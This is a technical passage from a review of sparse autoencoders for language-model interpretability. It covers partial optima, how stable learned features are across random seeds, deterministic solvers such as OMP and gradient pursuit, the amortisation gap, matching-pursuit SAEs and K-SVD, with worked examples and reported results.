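Tang and colleagues show that this is a partial optimum. In fact no small change to the encoder and decoder together lowers the loss either. After a small change, the first neuron's inputs are still near 1 and the second's are still near 0, so the first neuron still fires for both features. Both reconstructions are then multiples of the same atom. If u = (u₁, u₂) is the direction of that atom, with length 1, the best multiples leave squared errors of 1 − u₁² and 1 − u₂², which add up to

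2 − (u₁² + u₂²) = 1.

No choice of u gives a smaller squared error. The two features form the 2×2 identity matrix, while two multiples of one atom form a rank-one matrix. The best rank-one approximation of the identity has squared error 1.

This argument depends on the rule that only one neuron may fire. With ReLU alone, the second neuron could respond weakly to the first feature and add a little of (1, −1), which would reduce the error. Gradient descent starting exactly at the example would still not move, because the second neuron's encoder and decoder weights are all zero, and changing either set alone has no effect.

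The minimum is also flat. The shared atom can turn from the diagonal toward (1,0) while the loss stays at 1, provided that the encoder adjusts. When the atom reaches (1,0), the first neuron no longer responds to the second feature, and the second neuron can learn it. Training noise could in principle move the atom along this path, but the gradient along it is zero.

With random starting weights, one neuron has the larger input for both features half the time. The other neuron then doesn't fire and receives no gradient, so it can only start learning if training reduces the first neuron's input for one of the features. Whether the run separates the features can therefore depend on the encoder's four random starting weights.

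Tang and colleagues prove that such points are common in their simplified setting. Whenever an encoder can divide the features among neurons so that some neuron serves two or more of them, that division has a partial optimum with positive loss. They do not prove that gradient descent ends up at these points. Their evidence from practice is a test on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE with 131,072 neurons. Reinitializing dead neurons after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss than leaving them alone, as one would expect if some of them had been stuck.

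### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong atoms

Zero loss does not guarantee that an SAE has learned the true directions. Tang and colleagues show that an SAE reaches zero on their simplified loss exactly when it reconstructs every feature that appears alone. If there are more neurons than features, many SAEs satisfy this condition. In their example with four true directions, an SAE has nearly zero loss even though none of its learned directions matches a true one.

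A case with two features is easy to check by hand. Let the features again be (1,0) and (0,1), and let the SAE have three atoms:

u = (1,1)/√2, v = (1,−1)/√2, and −v.

The encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each atom and applies ReLU. For (1,0), the inner products with u, v and −v are 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71, so u and v fire. For (0,1), u and −v fire. In both cases the weighted sum of the firing atoms reconstructs the activation exactly, even though every atom is 45 degrees from the nearest feature.

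A sparsity penalty rules out this solution because its coefficients for each feature add up to 1.41, when a single coefficient of 1 would do. But the penalty can also favour a wrong atom. If the two features always appeared together at equal strength, u alone would represent the pair with a coefficient of 1.41, while the true atoms would need coefficients adding up to 2. The dictionary with the lowest loss would then merge the two features.

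Tang and colleagues also measured recovery on synthetic activations with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest encoder outputs, found about 85% of the features with a cosine of at least 0.95. ReLU SAEs found none, and their best matches had an average cosine of 0.205. A random dictionary of the same size would average about 0.15, so the ReLU SAEs had learned very little. They may have been badly tuned, which makes the result weak evidence against ReLU SAEs in general.

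### Changing only the seed

The true features of a trained language model are unknown, but we can train an SAE on it twice and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gave every SAE the same data in the same order and changed only the seed for the starting weights. They first trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

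They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 atoms, the figure was 30%.

Training more SAEs did not produce a complete list of features. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. An automated procedure found good descriptions for many of these unmatched features, so a single run probably misses features that a researcher could have interpreted.

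Larger dictionaries and more active atoms lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. ReLU SAEs trained with the sum-of-coefficients penalty had more overlap than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful decomposition but should not be taken as the list of features the model "truly" uses. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend presenting them as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting how stable they are across seeds.

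The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance in hundreds of dimensions, but it allows an angle of about 45.6 degrees, so two runs can share a feature under this rule by finding only roughly similar directions. In the example with three atoms, u, v and −v would each pass as a match for a true feature, although none of them is one.

### The case for consistent SAEs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that the instability is largely avoidable. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M, paired the atoms of different runs, and averaged the absolute cosines of the pairs. The average was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. Because this is an average similarity, it is not comparable with the 42% of features that passed a threshold in Paulo and Belrose's experiment. Still, about 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, which is encouraging. A language model rated the similarity of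 those pairs' automatically generated descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 on average, against 1.7 for the least similar group.

The 0.80 is probably somewhat flattering, because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest score on the same three runs. But Nelson and colleagues, who used a standard training recipe with 4,096 atoms on another layer, measured a similar 0.81. The codes agreed less. After pairing the atoms, only about 40% of the atoms that were active in either SAE for a given activation were active in both. (Recomputing the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit is a separate test, for the next section.)

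Song and colleagues also found that consistency was higher for features that occur more often. The 127 rarest features had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. Rare features have few training examples, and a dictionary of limited size gains little by reserving an atom for one.

They explain why consistency is possible at all with a theorem about exact sparse factorizations. The theorem assumes the spark condition, which requires that two different codes with at most k active atoms never produce the same activation. The running dictionary fails this condition at k = 2. If the condition holds and the reconstruction is exact for a suitable collection of codes, the dictionary is unique except for the order and scale of its atoms.

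The size of that collection limits what the theorem can explain. It contains k times the square of the number of possible supports, which is more than 10¹⁶⁰ codes for 4,096 atoms and k = 32. Even the smallest synthetic test by Song and colleagues, with 16 features of which 3 were active, would require 940,800 codes, and they used only 50,000 samples. TopK SAEs still matched the true features in that test with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. The theorem's requirement is evidently much stricter than necessary, so something else must explain why TopK SAEs succeeded.

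In their other synthetic tests, the results depended on the size of the dictionary. With 160 atoms for 80 true features, the best matches to the true features averaged 0.95, but the average match between two runs was only 0.77 because each run used its spare atoms differently. With 80 atoms for 800 features, the average fell to 0.75 for matches to the true features and 0.60 for matches between runs, since a dictionary of that size could not hold every feature.

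Studies still disagree about which type of SAE is steadier from run to run. Song and colleagues favour TopK, while Paulo and Belrose favour ReLU. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports a possible explanation suggested by Paulo and Belrose, that the studies had different proportions of dead atoms. An atom that never fires gets little or no training and stays close to its random start, so it will rarely match anything in another run. The ReLU SAEs of Song and colleagues did have many atoms that fired very rarely, which lowered their score.

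### Unstable features in stable subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained enough SAEs to score how consistently each feature reappears across runs. Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms each on a middle layer of the language model GPT-2. They trained all 96 on the same activations in the same order, so the SAEs differed only in their starting weights. A feature's score is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain an atom whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. A feature is unstable if its score is at most 0.05 and stable if it is at least 0.95.

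The average score was about 0.75, and most features scored near the top or bottom of the scale. Roughly half were stable and 8 to 10% were unstable, though the figures vary slightly within the paper. Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the measurement with other language models, layers, dictionary sizes and types of SAE. The table gives some of their results for the same GPT-2 layer. JumpReLU is a ReLU with a learned cutoff for each atom, and explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

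| SAE type | Active atoms | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are by far the most stable here, which supports Paulo and Belrose, but they also reconstruct the activations worst. In other settings, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M with 65,536 atoms. Quoting any single percentage as the instability of SAEs would therefore be unwise.

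The unstable features mattered less to the language model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned spelling, such as words that start with certain letters. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing the stable ones.

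They also found the main directions along which one run's unstable atoms vary. These directions accounted for another run's unstable atoms nearly as well as for the first run's. So the runs find largely the same subspace but divide it into different atoms, much as (1,0) and (0,1) span the same plane as u and v. The subspace is fairly large, however. By their measure of effective dimension, the unstable atoms occupy about 60 to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable atoms.

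Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data in 32 dimensions to confirm that the mechanism can work. The data had 80 features in general directions and 20 that lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this does not show that every unstable feature in a real model has the same origin.

### Agreement that comes from a shared start

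The easiest way to make two runs agree is to start them from the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung examined archetypal SAEs, whose atoms must stay close to weighted averages of fixed reference points. Another group had reported that these SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones, but in that comparison the archetypal runs all started from the same decoder, built from cluster centres of the activations, while the ordinary SAEs started from different random decoders.

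Brzozowski and Chung tracked the distance between pairs of dictionaries during training on Pythia-160M, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest counterpart, averaged over atoms. Ordinary TopK SAEs with different random starts steadily converged to a distance of about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. Archetypal SAEs with a shared start stayed at about zero throughout, but with different random starts their distance fell only from 0.88 to about 0.35. In a separate test, a shared start cut the final distance between paired atoms in ordinary SAEs from 0.200 to 0.112, lower than the 0.170 for archetypal SAEs.

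These experiments cover one layer of one language model and one class of images, so they do not rule out a benefit from the archetypal constraint elsewhere. They show that agreement between runs is evidence about the data only if the runs started from different points. Paulo and Belrose give a similar warning about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all used the same seed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and the shared seed probably contributed to their success.

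Fixing the seed is good practice because it lets other people reproduce a run, but it doesn't make that run's atoms more likely to be right.

### What a perfect optimizer would change

If training always found a dictionary with the lowest possible loss, merged features like those in the two-neuron example would disappear, because separating them lowers the loss to zero. Dead atoms would disappear wherever using them improves the fit. Differences caused by stopping a run too early would also disappear.

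Even a perfect optimizer could return different dictionaries on different runs if several share the lowest loss. With the reconstruction loss alone, for example, the true atoms and the three atoms u, v and −v both reach zero. Spare atoms also allow several best dictionaries, and features crowded into a low-dimensional subspace can too. Exact ties are probably rare in real data, since some division of the subspace will fit slightly better than the rest, but a slightly different sample of activations might favour another division. A perfect optimizer would also reliably return the wrong atom when the penalty favours merging two features that always appear together.

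Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the non-convexity of the loss, which produces many local minima. This explains why runs can end at different minima, but not whether some of those minima are better than others, and a better optimizer helps only if some are. Even a convex loss would not guarantee that runs agree, since the lasso is convex and can have several optimal codes.

It is hard to tell from the experiments how much each kind of cause contributes, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a language-model SAE. In the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens, so insufficient training probably isn't the only cause. They also built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained almost as much variance as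 an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Quite different dictionaries can therefore fit about equally well, which suggests that near-ties are common.

Nelson and colleagues lean toward the other explanation, that optimization is the main remaining barrier for this type of SAE. Their evidence is an experiment that replaced the one-pass encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. On synthetic data with a true sparse dictionary, the average cosine between runs rose from 0.933 to 0.999. On Pythia-160M, reconstruction also improved, but agreement between runs fell from 0.858 to 0.797. Near-ties would produce the same pattern, though, if a more flexible encoder lets more dictionaries fit well. The same training procedure found a consistent dictionary on the synthetic data, where a true one existed, so the activations of a real language model may not have one best dictionary.

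## Running a deterministic solver on a learned dictionary

After training an SAE, one can keep its decoder as the dictionary, discard its encoder, and compute the codes with a classical solver. The dictionary still depends on the seed, but the solver computes each code deterministically from the dictionary and the activation. This hybrid can reconstruct activations better than the original SAE, but its codes are not necessarily more reproducible. In the most direct test on real activations, they were less reproducible.

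### Discarding the encoder

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt credit the idea to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who tried it in 2024 under the name inference-time optimization. The team mainly wanted to compare dictionaries fairly. An SAE's reconstruction error comes from both its encoder and its dictionary, and using the same solver on every dictionary separates the two.

Their solver was gradient pursuit, which selects atoms as matching pursuit does, then updates the chosen coefficients with one gradient step on the squared error. OMP would refit all of those coefficients by least squares, which is awkward to do for thousands of activations at once on a graphics processor. The gradient takes almost no extra computation, because the selection step has already computed the inner product of every atom with the residual r. If g holds those inner products for the chosen atoms and zeros elsewhere,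 and c = Dg, the best step length is ⟨r, c⟩/‖c‖². The team also required nonnegative coefficients, so their version selects the atom with the largest signed correlation and resets any negative coefficient to zero.

On the running example with this sign rule, gradient pursuit has a squared error of 0.26 after three steps, compared with 0.44 for matching pursuit and 0 for OMP.

The team judged reconstructions by how much of the language model's performance survived when they replaced the real activations. In a one-layer model, gradient pursuit clearly outperformed the original encoders at the same number of active atoms, while a random dictionary did very badly with the same solver. The best dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active atoms per activation. It remained the best even when gradient pursuit could use only about 20 atoms, outperforming dictionaries trained at that sparsity.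 The team saw similar results in larger models. The best sparsity for training a dictionary may therefore differ from the best sparsity for a person reading the decomposition, and a separate solver lets a researcher choose the two independently.

Gradient pursuit selected atoms that fitted better than the encoder's, as well as assigning better coefficients. The team tested this by keeping the encoder's top k atoms and optimizing their coefficients, and gradient pursuit still did better. For one feature they examined closely, the two methods gave strongly correlated coefficients when the feature was strongly present, but barely correlated ones when it was weakly active. They inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, which is little evidence either way.

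### Why one pass is not enough

The amortisation gap is how much worse a trained encoder's code is than the best code available in the same dictionary. In the running example with λ = 0.25, soft thresholding gives a lasso objective of 0.81 and the minimum is about 0.435, so the gap is about 0.38. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation. More training can therefore close the gap only if the encoder is expressive enough.

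O'Neill and colleagues prove that the standard SAE encoder, one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, is never expressive enough to handle every sparse code. The dictionary in the running example is small enough to show why. If coefficients must be nonnegative, every activation made from at most two atoms has exactly one code that uses at most two atoms, so a solver that tried every pair would always find it.

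The encoder has a row w and an offset b for the atom d4. For the activation d4 alone, the output should be 1, so ⟨w, d4⟩ + b = 1. The output for d4 + e1 should also be 1, so ⟨w, e1⟩ = 0, and the same argument gives ⟨w, e2⟩ = 0 and ⟨w, e3⟩ = 0. But d4 is a multiple of e1 + e2 + e3, so ⟨w, d4⟩ = 0 and b must be 1. The encoder therefore outputs 1 for d4 on every activation, including e1 alone.

The general proof is based on matrix rank. Before the ReLU, the encoder's outputs for a code z are WDz. WD is an m × m matrix, but its rank is at most d because the activation Dz has only d entries. Correct outputs for every feature alone and every pair of features would require the off-diagonal entries of WD to be zero and the diagonal entries to be nonzero. Such a matrix has rank m, which is impossible when m is greater than d. The ReLU does not remove this limit, because it leaves positive outputs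 unchanged.

O'Neill and colleagues also assume the restricted isometry property, but the rank argument doesn't use it. That assumption only ensures that a better solver could have succeeded.

The theorem applies to a strict standard, under which the encoder must recover exact coefficients in a single pass for every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is therefore compatible with earlier proofs that one-layer encoders succeed with high probability on random codes, provided their weights start near the true dictionary. The theorem also doesn't rule out using the encoder to choose the support and least squares to find the coefficients. The guarantee for one-step thresholding covers this method if the atoms overlap little and the coefficients have similar sizes. The theorem shows that a gap exists, but measuring how much it matters requires experiments.

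### Measuring the gap

In their main synthetic data, O'Neill and colleagues used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. A solver could simply try all 560 supports, so any difficulty that the encoder has is its own. They paired the learned features with the true ones and averaged the absolute correlations between their coefficients, in three settings:

- With the true codes available as training targets, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.
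- With the true dictionary given but not the codes, adding a hidden layer raised the score by nearly 10%. Inference-time optimization, starting from the SAE's code, scored highest of all.
- With neither given, inference-time optimization on the SAE's learned dictionary did about as well as the SAE's own encoder. Sparse coding, which uses an iterative solver while learning the dictionary too, scored more than 10% higher than both.

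The third result is the most relevant to language models, because their true dictionary is unknown. The solver's clear advantage on the true atoms disappeared on learned ones. It used a plain gradient method, and O'Neill and colleagues say a pursuit method might have done better. But when the dictionary has the wrong atoms, a more exact code is not necessarily closer to the true code.

They also trained three systems, each with 16,896 atoms, on the 768-dimensional activations of a layer of GPT-2 Small. One was an ordinary SAE, one had an encoder with a hidden layer, and one computed its codes with 100 steps of an iterative solver. A language model wrote descriptions of 500 features per system, and a second copy used each description to predict which text examples would activate the feature. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer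 and about 0.6 for the other two.

I wouldn't read much into the iterative solver's low score, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to poor tuning. Its reconstruction was also the worst of the three. The scoring is a little puzzling, because always guessing "active" would give an F1 of 0.67 with equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples. Each system also learned its own dictionary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

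The high score for the hidden layer is relevant to Bricken and colleagues' worry that a strong method might find features that the language model cannot access. O'Neill and colleagues argue that restricting encoders to one layer is too cautious, since many layers of computation produce the activations in the first place. Their result is good evidence that a stronger encoder need not produce uninterpretable features, but a score for descriptions cannot show whether the language model uses those features.

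### Re-encoding SAEs from different seeds

If codes differ between seeds partly because encoders are inaccurate, a deterministic solver should bring the codes closer together. Nelson and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with several seeds, matching atoms between each pair of runs, and computing the codes twice, once with each SAE's encoder and once with OMP on its dictionary. Every dictionary had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active.

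Agreement is the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in either. Both TopK and AbsTopK SAEs were trained. An AbsTopK SAE keeps the k outputs largest in absolute value, so its coefficients can be negative. DINOv2 is an image model.

| Activations | SAE | Mean cosine of paired atoms | Agreement with own encoders | Agreement with OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random atoms | TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
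| Synthetic, random atoms | AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, clustered atoms | AbsTopK | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |

On synthetic data with random atoms, OMP nearly doubled the agreement for AbsTopK. In terms of the 40 active atoms, two runs shared roughly 26 with their own encoders and 38 with OMP. The two runs had learned nearly the same dictionary, and the encoders were failing to make use of it. (TopK did badly here for a simpler reason. Half of the synthetic coefficients were negative, which its codes cannot represent.)

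On Pythia-160M, OMP lowered the agreement between runs. AbsTopK runs shared roughly 31 of 40 atoms when they used their own encoders, but only 23 when they used OMP. OMP also lowered agreement on the image model.

The solver was deterministic in both runs, but its output depends on the activation and the dictionary, and the dictionary varied with the seed. A deterministic function can shrink or enlarge differences in its input, and OMP seems to have enlarged them on real activations.

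Some of the disagreement for TopK may arise because standard OMP allows negative coefficients. If a dictionary contains an atom and its near-opposite, OMP can use either one for the same purpose. This is a less likely explanation for AbsTopK, where the drop on Pythia was larger. Counting the atoms that differ between runs also seems to overstate the disagreement. For AbsTopK on Pythia, the difference between two runs' OMP codes was about 29% as long as a typical code, compared with 21% for the encoders. Strong coefficients presumably agree much better than weak ones, as the DeepMind team found when comparing gradient pursuit with an encoder.

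Nelson and colleagues call OMP an "oracle", which is too generous. On their synthetic data, the activations are exact combinations of 40 atoms, so there is a right answer for OMP to find. On Pythia, the SAEs leave about 17% of the squared length of a typical activation unexplained, and there may be no right answer for the last of the 40 atoms. Their main results also omit the reconstruction error of the OMP codes, so it is hard to tell whether the lower agreement came with a better fit.

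### A half-degree difference

In the running example, OMP can turn a tiny difference between dictionaries into a large difference between codes. Suppose that two training runs learn the same e1, e2 and e3, but the first run's fourth atom is (1,1,1)/√3 and the second's points along (1, 1, 0.98). These directions are about half a degree apart, so the dictionaries agree almost perfectly by cosine similarity, the usual measure. The activation is (1, 0.73, 0).

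In the first run, the correlation with e1 is 1 and the correlation with the fourth atom is 0.999, so OMP selects e1, then e2, and the error is zero. In the second run, the correlation with the fourth atom is 1.005, so OMP selects that atom first. It then selects e3 to cancel the unwanted third coordinate, which leaves a squared error of about 0.036 and a code that has no atoms in common with the first.

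A one-pass encoder that keeps the two largest correlations picks e1 and the fourth atom in both runs. This support is stable but fits badly, with a squared error of about 0.27 even after a least-squares refit. An encoder can thus be more consistent across seeds than a more accurate solver, because it repeats the same mistake while the solver responds to small differences. The encoders' higher agreement on Pythia may partly reflect such repeated mistakes, so it isn't strong evidence that their codes are better.

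Codes can differ even if the dictionaries are identical. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a construction that is easiest to see for k = 2. In that case, the dictionary contains e1, e2 and two more atoms in the same plane, proportional to (1, κ) and (κ, 1) for some κ between 0 and 1. Either pair can reproduce every vector in the plane exactly. For any encoder, another continuous encoder reconstructs equally well but uses different atoms on some activations, so training on reconstruction error alone gives no reason to prefer either one.

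For larger k, they use the same pairs and put every atom of the dictionary into one k-dimensional subspace, which no SAE trained on real activations would do. The theorem therefore shows a limit on what dictionary stability can guarantee, but it does not estimate how often codes differ. It also applies to encoders that are free to vary. OMP on the same dictionary would return the same code in both runs, apart from ties, but only because its selection rule picks one of several equally good explanations. With κ = 1/2 and the activation (1,1), for instance, it starts with one of the two tilted atoms. Getting the same code in both runs would therefore not show which pair the network used.

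### Overlap between atoms that occur together

What would make a solver's codes stable under small changes in the dictionary? Roughly, the atoms that compete to explain the same activation should not overlap much. Nelson and colleagues turn this into something they can measure and train for, using their approximate form of the restricted isometry property. Checking every set of 80 atoms is out of the question, so for each activation they take the 80 atoms with the largest encoder outputs, before the encoder discards all but 40. These are the atoms most likely to be confused with one another. For a set S, they compute the average squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S. For atoms of length 1, this equals

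(1/|S|) Σ ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩² over all ordered pairs i ≠ j in S.

The value is zero when the atoms in S are perpendicular. It would average about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, and the AbsTopK dictionaries learned from random synthetic atoms came close, at 0.106. On Pythia it was 0.183, so atoms that compete for the same activation overlap noticeably more than random ones.

Adding this quantity to the training loss as a penalty lowered it to 0.114 on Pythia. Agreement between the OMP codes of different runs rose from 0.398 to 0.472, even though the dictionaries became slightly less stable, with the average cosine between paired atoms falling from 0.873 to 0.858. This is the paper's best evidence that overlap, and not only the difference between dictionaries, limits what a solver can do. However, agreement between the encoder's codes fell from 0.631 to 0.526, so the penalty makes codes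 less consistent for anyone who intends to keep the encoder.

Because the measure is an average, it can miss an isolated problem. A pair of duplicate atoms in a set of 80 adds only 0.025 to it, even though that pair alone violates the isometry condition.

The theorem connecting approximate isometry to stability also needs small reconstruction errors, and how small is sobering. For 40 active atoms and activations of length 1, the full statement limits the error on every activation to at most about 1/150, even for perpendicular atoms. The penalized SAEs on Pythia leave an error with a typical length of about 0.42. The theorem supports the general idea that less overlap and better reconstruction favour stability, but it guarantees nothing for these SAEs. (Nelson and colleagues also had to strengthen one of its assumptions, about how varied the codes are, after a computer-checked version of the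 proof exposed a mistake.)

### Learned encoders with several steps

Instead of replacing the encoder after training, one can train a better one. Nelson and colleagues start from z⁽⁰⁾ = 0 and repeat

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(Sz⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b))

five times, where S is now a learned matrix with m rows and m columns. To see what it can do, set W = ηDᵀ and S = I − ηDᵀD, and ignore the offset b. Each pass then takes a gradient step on the squared error and keeps the k largest coefficients, so an atom can lose its place once others have explained its part of the activation. Training may find a better S and W than these. Since the later passes depend on which atoms survived the earlier ones, the rank argument against one-pass encoders no longer applies.

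On synthetic data with random atoms, this encoder cut the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001 and raised agreement between runs from 0.487 to 0.997. This matched OMP, so the amortisation gap had caused nearly all of the disagreement there. On Pythia, the error fell from 0.179 to 0.148, but agreement also fell, from 0.526 to 0.375, and OMP on the new dictionaries did no better, at 0.343. The encoder made little difference on a standard test of how well individual features predict known concepts, where all four SAE designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

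The extra passes added only 10 to 15% to training time at this size, but the matrix S grows with the square of the number of atoms. It has about 17 million entries with 4,096 atoms and would have 17 billion with 131,072, so larger dictionaries would need some way to compress it.

### Matching pursuit inside training

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses a classical solver as the encoder throughout training. Its MP-SAE has no separate encoder weights. It runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps, using the current dictionary both to select atoms and to subtract their contributions from the residual. Gradient descent then adjusts the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. The loss is still non-convex, so the learned dictionary depends on the starting point.

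*From Flat to Hierarchical* uses matching pursuit to capture hierarchies of concepts. In its account, the direction of a parent concept such as "animal" should be roughly perpendicular to those of its children, such as "dog" and "cat", while the children's directions may overlap with each other. Matching pursuit suits this arrangement because it can subtract the parent first and then choose among the children using what remains. In tests on a synthetic tree of concepts, the MP-SAE preserved the structure within and between levels, while existing SAEs, including some designed for hierarchies, did not. Because the residual depends on earlier selections, later steps can also pick up features that no single linear reading of the activation would reveal.

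The paper also claims two advantages that are more practical. A user can change the number of active atoms after training, and each additional step lowers the reconstruction error or leaves it unchanged. An ordinary TopK SAE often gets worse when the number of active atoms differs from the number used in training. But matching pursuit has both advantages with any dictionary, so running it on an ordinary SAE's decoder would provide them without retraining.

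An independent test on Gemma-2 2B, a small language model, was much less encouraging. It compared MP-SAEs with two other recent types, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, at the same sparsity levels. All had about 32,000 atoms and were trained on 300 million tokens. The MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations best but did worse on sparse probing, which measures how well one or a few features can predict a known concept. The probing used more than 140 datasets, and the MP-SAEs trailed with both 1 feature and 16.

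They also showed more feature absorption, in which an atom for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific atom already covers that concept. For instance, an atom for words beginning with S may not activate on "snake" if the snake atom already includes that information. This was surprising because an architecture built for hierarchy should keep the general atom active. Greedy selection may be part of the reason. In the running example, matching pursuit first selects the compound atom d4 instead of the two simpler atoms that made up the activation. A dictionary trained with such a solver can save steps by combining several concepts in one atom, which improves reconstruction at a given sparsity but makes the atoms harder to use separately.

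Matching pursuit is also slow, because each step needs about as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder and the steps have to run one after another. Training took about a day on one graphics processor, while a comparable ordinary SAE took about two hours. Without a cap on the number of steps, training could exceed 100 hours. Fixing the number of steps at 85 made training more than three times faster with no visible loss of quality.

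The researcher who ran the test described it as informal, and it covered only one layer of one model. He advised treating MP-SAEs as a promising subject for architecture research, but trying a BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAE first when the aim is to interpret a language model.

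## Dictionaries built without gradient descent

Replacing an SAE's encoder with a solver does not change how the dictionary was learned, but several methods also build the dictionary without gradient descent. K-SVD refits one atom at a time with a singular value decomposition. ITDA adds an activation to the dictionary when the existing atoms reconstruct it badly. ICA Lens searches for directions along which the activations are least like a bell curve, and SpLiCE takes its atoms from a list of words. None of these methods uses a learning rate, but their dictionaries still depend on choices that the activations do not determine, such as the random starting atoms, the order of the data or the word list.

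### K-SVD: refitting one atom at a time

K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein introduced in 2006, starts with m random atoms and alternates between two steps:

- Code: with the dictionary fixed, compute a sparse code for every activation with a solver such as matching pursuit.
- Update: go through the atoms in turn. For atom dⱼ, take only the activations whose codes use it and subtract what all the other atoms contribute to them. The remainders form the columns of a matrix E. Then replace dⱼ and its coefficients with the pair that fits E best.

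The update chooses the new atom u and its coefficient vector c to minimize ‖E − ucᵀ‖². Because ucᵀ has rank one, the minimizer is the best rank-one approximation of E, which the SVD gives. The new atom is therefore the left singular vector of E with the largest singular value, and c is that singular value times the matching right singular vector. The result is unique up to sign unless the two largest singular values are equal.

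Updating an atom never raises the squared error, because the old atom and its coefficients are among the rank-one candidates. The coding step can raise it, because matching pursuit starts again from zero and may end with a worse support than last time.

Although each K-SVD update is an exact minimization, the final dictionary can be far from the best one. Suppose the activations are a = (1, 0.5, 0) and b = (0.5, 1, 0), and the dictionary has two atoms, with one active per activation. The best dictionary consists of a and b, rescaled, and has no error. If K-SVD starts with (1,1,0)/√2 and e3, both activations use the first atom, because they correlate with it at about 1.06 and with e3 at 0. The first atom is already the best single direction for the pair, so the update changes nothing. The atom e3 stays unused, and the total squared error stays at 0.25. If K-SVD starts with e1 and e2 instead,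 each activation gets its own atom, and one round of updates brings the error to zero.

A random start can easily end the same way. If one atom has the larger correlation with both activations, the first update moves it to the diagonal. The other atom then stays unused unless it already lies within about 18 degrees of a or b, or of their negatives. An implementation can reset unused atoms, but the choice of reset rule also affects the result.

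*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) explains where this dependence comes from. The direction of greatest variance among the activations that truly contain an atom approximates that atom. K-SVD has to use its current dictionary to estimate which activations those are, so an early error can persist.

The starting dictionary hardly matters on easy data. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013) reports a test on between 128 and 16,384 synthetic signals, in which K-SVD gave the same results whether it started from the true dictionary or a random one. But each signal of length 1 had a coefficient of at least 0.99 on a single atom, so it was nearly obvious which signals belonged together. The test is therefore weak evidence about activations with dozens of active atoms.

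### K-SVD at the scale of language models

Classic K-SVD is far too slow for this field. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, estimate that it would need over 30 days to build 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million activations of Gemma-2 2B, with 20 atoms active at a time. Their version takes about eight minutes on a machine with 128 processor threads.

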